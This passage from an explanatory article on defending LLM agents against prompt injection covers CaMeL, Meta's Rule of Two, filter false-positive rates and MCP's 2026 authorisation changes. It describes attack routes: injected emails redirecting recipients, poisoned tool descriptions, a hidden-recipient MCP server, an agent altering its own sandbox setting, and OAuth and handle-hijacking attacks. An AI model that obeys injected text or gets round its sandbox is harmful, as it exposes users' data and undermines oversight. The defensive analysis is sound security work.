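Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is designed to keep more of the agent's usefulness. It separates the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on a design he proposed in April 2023.

In Willison's design, a privileged model receives the user's request and plans the tool calls. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by placeholders, so it can tell the software to display a summary without receiving the summary's text. An instruction in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

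The DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes, and an instruction in them could make it return the attacker's address instead. The document would then go to the attacker, even though the plan hadn't changed.

CaMeL closes this gap by recording where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, and a custom interpreter runs the program. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, that record a value's source and who may read it. If a step computes y from x₁ to xₙ, the record of sources in effect follows this rule:

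sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

An address taken from an email stays tagged as coming from that email, however many steps the program puts it through. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

In Willison's example, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

| Step in the plan | Source of the values | What the policy requires |
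|---|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | The user's request | Nothing, because fetching is always allowed |
| Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in the email | The email, which an outsider may have written | The answer must have the form of an email address |
| Send the reminder to that address | The recipient comes from the email, the subject and text from the user's request | The recipient must be trusted, or the user must approve |

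If the email contains an instruction to give the attacker's address as Bob's, the quarantined model may follow it. Because the address came from an email and is not one the user trusts, the interpreter asks the user before sending anything. This check doesn't depend on detecting the deception. The interpreter would send a reminder to an address the user already trusts without asking.

The same separation would have protected the owner of the Pac-Man game on GitHub. A request to look at the open issues would have produced a plan to fetch and summarise them. The attacker's issue could have corrupted the summary, but it could not have added a step that opened a private repository.

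### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

The DeepMind paper claims that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection attacks and defences, and provides strong guarantees against unintended actions. Willison had not seen such guarantees claimed for any other prompt injection defence. The guarantees are only as good as the policies, which someone has to write and maintain. The policy in the example checks whether the recipient is trusted, not whether the recipient is Bob, so an injection that supplied another trusted contact's address could send the reminder to the wrong colleague.

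A stricter policy would catch this by asking the user more often. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that users who are asked too often may start approving everything, and the researchers do not consider prompt injection solved.

CaMeL is also less suited to tasks whose steps depend on untrusted content. behuve-research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* points out that if a user asks the agent to do everything an email requests, the planning model cannot write a plan because it is not allowed to read the email. Fixing a Sentry error raises a similar problem. The planning model could have the quarantined model name the faulty file, but a repair based on the error report would still contain untrusted material, so somebody would have to review it before the agent ran it.

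CaMeL's interpreter controls only tool calls, so it cannot guarantee that a summary is true. An injected email could still make the quarantined model leave out an urgent deadline. CaMeL would not have stopped postmark-mcp either, because the server's code added a hidden recipient after the agent had made a legitimate call. Pinning and reviewing the server's code are better defences there. Poisoned tool descriptions are another danger. The planning model has to read descriptions of its tools, so if an attacker wrote them, untrusted text reaches the model that CaMeL is supposed to protect.

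Running two models adds work, but the second can be small because extracting an address is easier than writing a plan. It could run on the user's own computer, so the company that hosts the planning model would never receive the contents of the user's emails.

In June 2025, some of the same researchers helped write a paper on several designs for different kinds of agent. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the paper's 11 authors came from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. Their designs deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. A company that needs an agent for a few fixed jobs loses much less from this restriction than someone who wants a general assistant.

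### The Rule of Two

A developer can apply a simpler test without building an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, concerns three properties of an agent:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If each letter counts as 1 when the agent has the property and 0 when it does not, the rule is

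the agent may work without supervision only if A + B + C ≤ 2

The count covers one session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers harm that doesn't involve sending data out, such as deleting records.

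One of Meta's hypothetical examples is a public travel assistant that searches the web for information about destinations (property A) and uses the customer's private details to make bookings (B). The developer therefore has to restrict C. In Meta's design, the customer confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant can open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources. It cannot open an address it has written itself, which closes the route that EchoLeak used.

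Tenable's travel agent had all three properties and no supervision. It read untrustworthy messages from customers, could open everyone's bookings, and could change prices. Asking the customer to confirm changes would not have helped, because the attacker was the customer. Applying the rule would have shown the developer that something was wrong, but fixing it required checking who owned each booking.

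Willison (2025) welcomed the rule, but in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers* he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent without private data can still do harm if an attacker's text can get it to change something. Cline's issue-sorting job came close to that combination, since it held no publishing credentials but could tamper with the release job's files. Willison thought an exception for this pair would undermine the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

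The objection is sound, and other pairs have weaknesses too. An agent with B and C is safe only as long as its trusted sources are, and an attacker who takes over a colleague's account can write to the agent. Meta says the rule supplements measures such as giving an agent the least access it needs, and that it does not cover less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer.

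Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before opening internal systems. Injected text might still be in its context, but the agent could not send the private data out. Starting a new session is less reliable if the old one could change the agent's settings, as in the Codex attack.

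With MCP, a check for risky combinations of tools has to cover every server the user has connected. A March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) discusses a proposal to label tools by whether they read private data, receive untrusted content or can send data out. An application could then refuse to let one session combine all three. These labels would help with honest servers, but a malicious server could label its own tools as harmless.

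### How many harmless requests a filter stops

A filter is meant to recognise an injection before the model reads it. The NCSC is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison (2025) describes in *New prompt injection papers*, tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Contestants competing for a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

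Filters also block harmless text, and their developers are inconsistent in reporting how often this happens. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE. CASCADE compares text with known patterns, then measures how similar its meaning is to that of malicious and harmless examples. It allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. An optional local language model can review uncertain cases.

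In a test on 5,000 samples, CASCADE without the optional model had a false-positive rate of 1.51% if only blocked requests counted, and 11.70% if referrals counted too. The lower rate measures how often the software refuses harmless work. The higher rate is more relevant to staffing, because someone has to examine every referral.

CASCADE referred 68.5% of all the samples. This does not mean that it would refer two-thirds of a company's ordinary traffic, because most of the samples were attacks. The number of harmless samples follows from the 23 that it wrongly blocked:

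23 ÷ 0.0151 ≈ 1,520

The system referred about 10% of these harmless samples (11.70% minus 1.51%). At that rate, if an agent handled 200 harmless texts a day, a person would have to review about 20 of them.

The optional model converted 1,492 referrals into blocks, which would leave fewer cases for people to review. It ran on 32.6% of requests and took 2.5 seconds each time. When referrals and blocks were both counted as alarms, the model changed no results, so a study that published only that figure would have shown neither its benefit nor its delay.

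Even the 11.70% depends on how the researchers built their samples. They put 65.6% of the texts inside one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed whether a text was malicious. On the same texts, removing the templates raised the false-positive rate from 3.2% to 21.2% and lowered the detection rate from 98.0% to 86.0%. Real emails do not arrive in these templates, so the results without them are probably a better guide to performance in practice.

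The audit also found that CASCADE had not run as its developers had described. In the version without the optional model, every block after the first 48 requests came from a component meant to check the agent's output. The software had mistakenly applied that component to a copy of the input. Outside readers could find the error only because the developers published the individual records, and few developers publish this much evidence against their own product.

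Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six other defences for MCP and found usable false-positive rates for only three: MCPShield, MINDGUARD and a combination of measures by Jamshidi and colleagues. The figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| Defence | How it works | Harmless cases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | Patterns, similarity of meaning and optional review by a model | 1.51%, or 11.70% counting referrals |
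| MCPShield | A language model examines a server before, during and after a tool call | 2.35% to 29.41%, depending on the model |
| MINDGUARD | Software analyses which parts of the context influenced the model | 0.9% at the setting its developers highlight, up to 38.9% at others |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Signed tool descriptions, review by a model and fixed rules | 21.6% with all measures switched on |

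The last system also cut the share of tasks that agents completed from 93.5% to 78.4%. MINDGUARD needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that uses a model through a provider's interface cannot install it.

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of texts that contain an injection and f the false-positive rate. If the filter catches every injection, the share of its alarms that are real is

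π ÷ (π + f(1 − π))

The web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found about one injection per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1.51% would raise only about one real alarm in every 1,500. The share of real alarms would be higher in an inbox under deliberate attack, but staff who see hundreds of false alarms may well stop looking carefully. A filter is still useful for stopping crude attacks with little effort, but it should not be the only defence between an outsider's email and a payment tool.

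### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop an attack even after the model has followed the injected instructions, if the user notices what is wrong. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag. These are good reasons to expect fatigue, but they do not measure how often people approve an agent's malicious calls, so a developer has little basis for claiming that a prompt stops a particular share of attacks.

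Developers can make approval prompts more useful by showing them less often and including the fact the user needs to decide. CaMeL's interpreter, for example, could show that the recipient's address came from an email and not from the user's contacts. It also requests approval only when its policy does not already allow the call, so routine messages do not interrupt the user.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

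A sandbox limits which files a program can open and which addresses it can contact. It can protect a developer's cloud keys even if the user approves a malicious package and the agent runs it. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, unrestricted command access is the crucial link in a data theft, whether the command tool comes through MCP or is built into the application. Removing the keys and the open network connection breaks that link even if the model does not recognise the attack.

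Unlike filters, sandboxes do not raise false alarms about text, but they can block legitimate work, such as downloading a new package, which gives agents or their users a reason to switch them off. The Codex attack showed that the sandbox setting has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. Stolen data can also leave through an approved connection, as it did from GitHub's Copilot Agent.

Narrow credentials limit the damage inside services that the agent has to use, as a single-repository token would have done in the GitHub case. They do not stop the agent from doing harm with the access its job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised. A mail token that lets an agent answer a customer also lets it send that customer the wrong file, so the mail tool needs its own checks on recipients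 and attachments.

Calls that a sandbox or service refuses are also useful for detecting attacks. The NCSC expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection and recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones. A series of requests for repositories the agent isn't permitted to access could alert a company before an attempt succeeds. This works only if somebody reviews the log, preferably without using an agent that can act on instructions in it.

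### What MCP changed in July 2026

The protection that narrow credentials give also depends on how servers check them. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 sets rules for these checks when an application connects to a remote server with OAuth. Under this standard, an authorisation server issues the application a token after the user agrees, so the application does not need the user's password.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a client must name the MCP server for which it wants a token, and that server must reject tokens meant for another:

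accept the token ⇔ the token is valid and this server is its intended recipient

A server must also obtain a separate token before it contacts another service, instead of passing on the one it received. If every service follows these rules, a malicious calendar server cannot use its token to open the user's mail. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates the rule about intended recipients to mid-2025.

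The July revision added protection against mix-up attacks, in which a client sends a login code from an honest authorisation server to one that the attacker controls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that an authorisation server should identify itself in its response, and that if it does, the client must compare that identity with the one it recorded earlier. Clients must also keep each authorisation server's credentials separate and never use them with another. But because identification is only recommended, a server may omit it, and the client then cannot make the comparison.

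Another rule protects users of proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to an outside service under a single identity. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a user's earlier consent can remain in a browser cookie. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent page, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account. The proxy must therefore get the user's consent for each client before it forwards the request.

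The largest change is that the new version removes session IDs. Previously, a server could give a client a session ID, which the client returned in a header with each message, outside the tool's arguments. Now each request is independent, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that has to keep data between requests, such as a shopping basket, creates a handle for it, and the client sends the handle back as an ordinary tool argument.

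The model therefore has the handle in its context, and an injection could get the agent to reveal it. An attacker could then sign in to the same server and present the victim's handle. Servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. The guidance also recommends, but does not require, tying each handle to a user:

accept the handle ⇔ owner(handle) = user named in the verified token

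The difference between "must" and "should" matters here because a server could correctly verify the attacker's own token, never check who owns the basket, and let the attacker change it. The ownership check would stop this, but it would not help if an injection got the victim's own agent to change the basket, because the user and the handle would match.

### Who has to do the work

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revised MCP specification moves security work from the protocol to developers and the computers where agents run. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, warns that security products that monitor the network cannot detect these attacks. Kale also calls a stolen handle a valid credential, but this is true only if a server omits the ownership check.

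*Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the previous version also left each server's developer to manage session IDs and stored client data, and the older security guidance already had to address session hijacking. Kale is right, however, that there is one new exposure, because a handle in a tool argument has to pass through the model's context, while a session ID in a header did not.

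Akamai, which sells security products, raises a related concern about long jobs that pause for a person's approval. The server gives the client a record of where the job stopped, and the client returns it when the job resumes. A server that does not check the returned record could continue a different job from the one the person approved.

The specification also leaves the design of authorisation servers to the companies that build them and recommends short-lived tokens without setting their lifetime. Its token rules have no effect on a server that does not ask for a token. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which 40.55% had no authentication.

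Many developers of individual servers write a small tool and have no security team, so they would struggle to do all of this themselves. The official software kits could do more of it for them. According to Kale, the four main kits supported the new version within a day of its release. If those kits tied every handle to its owner by default, even developers who had never heard of handle hijacking would be protected against it.
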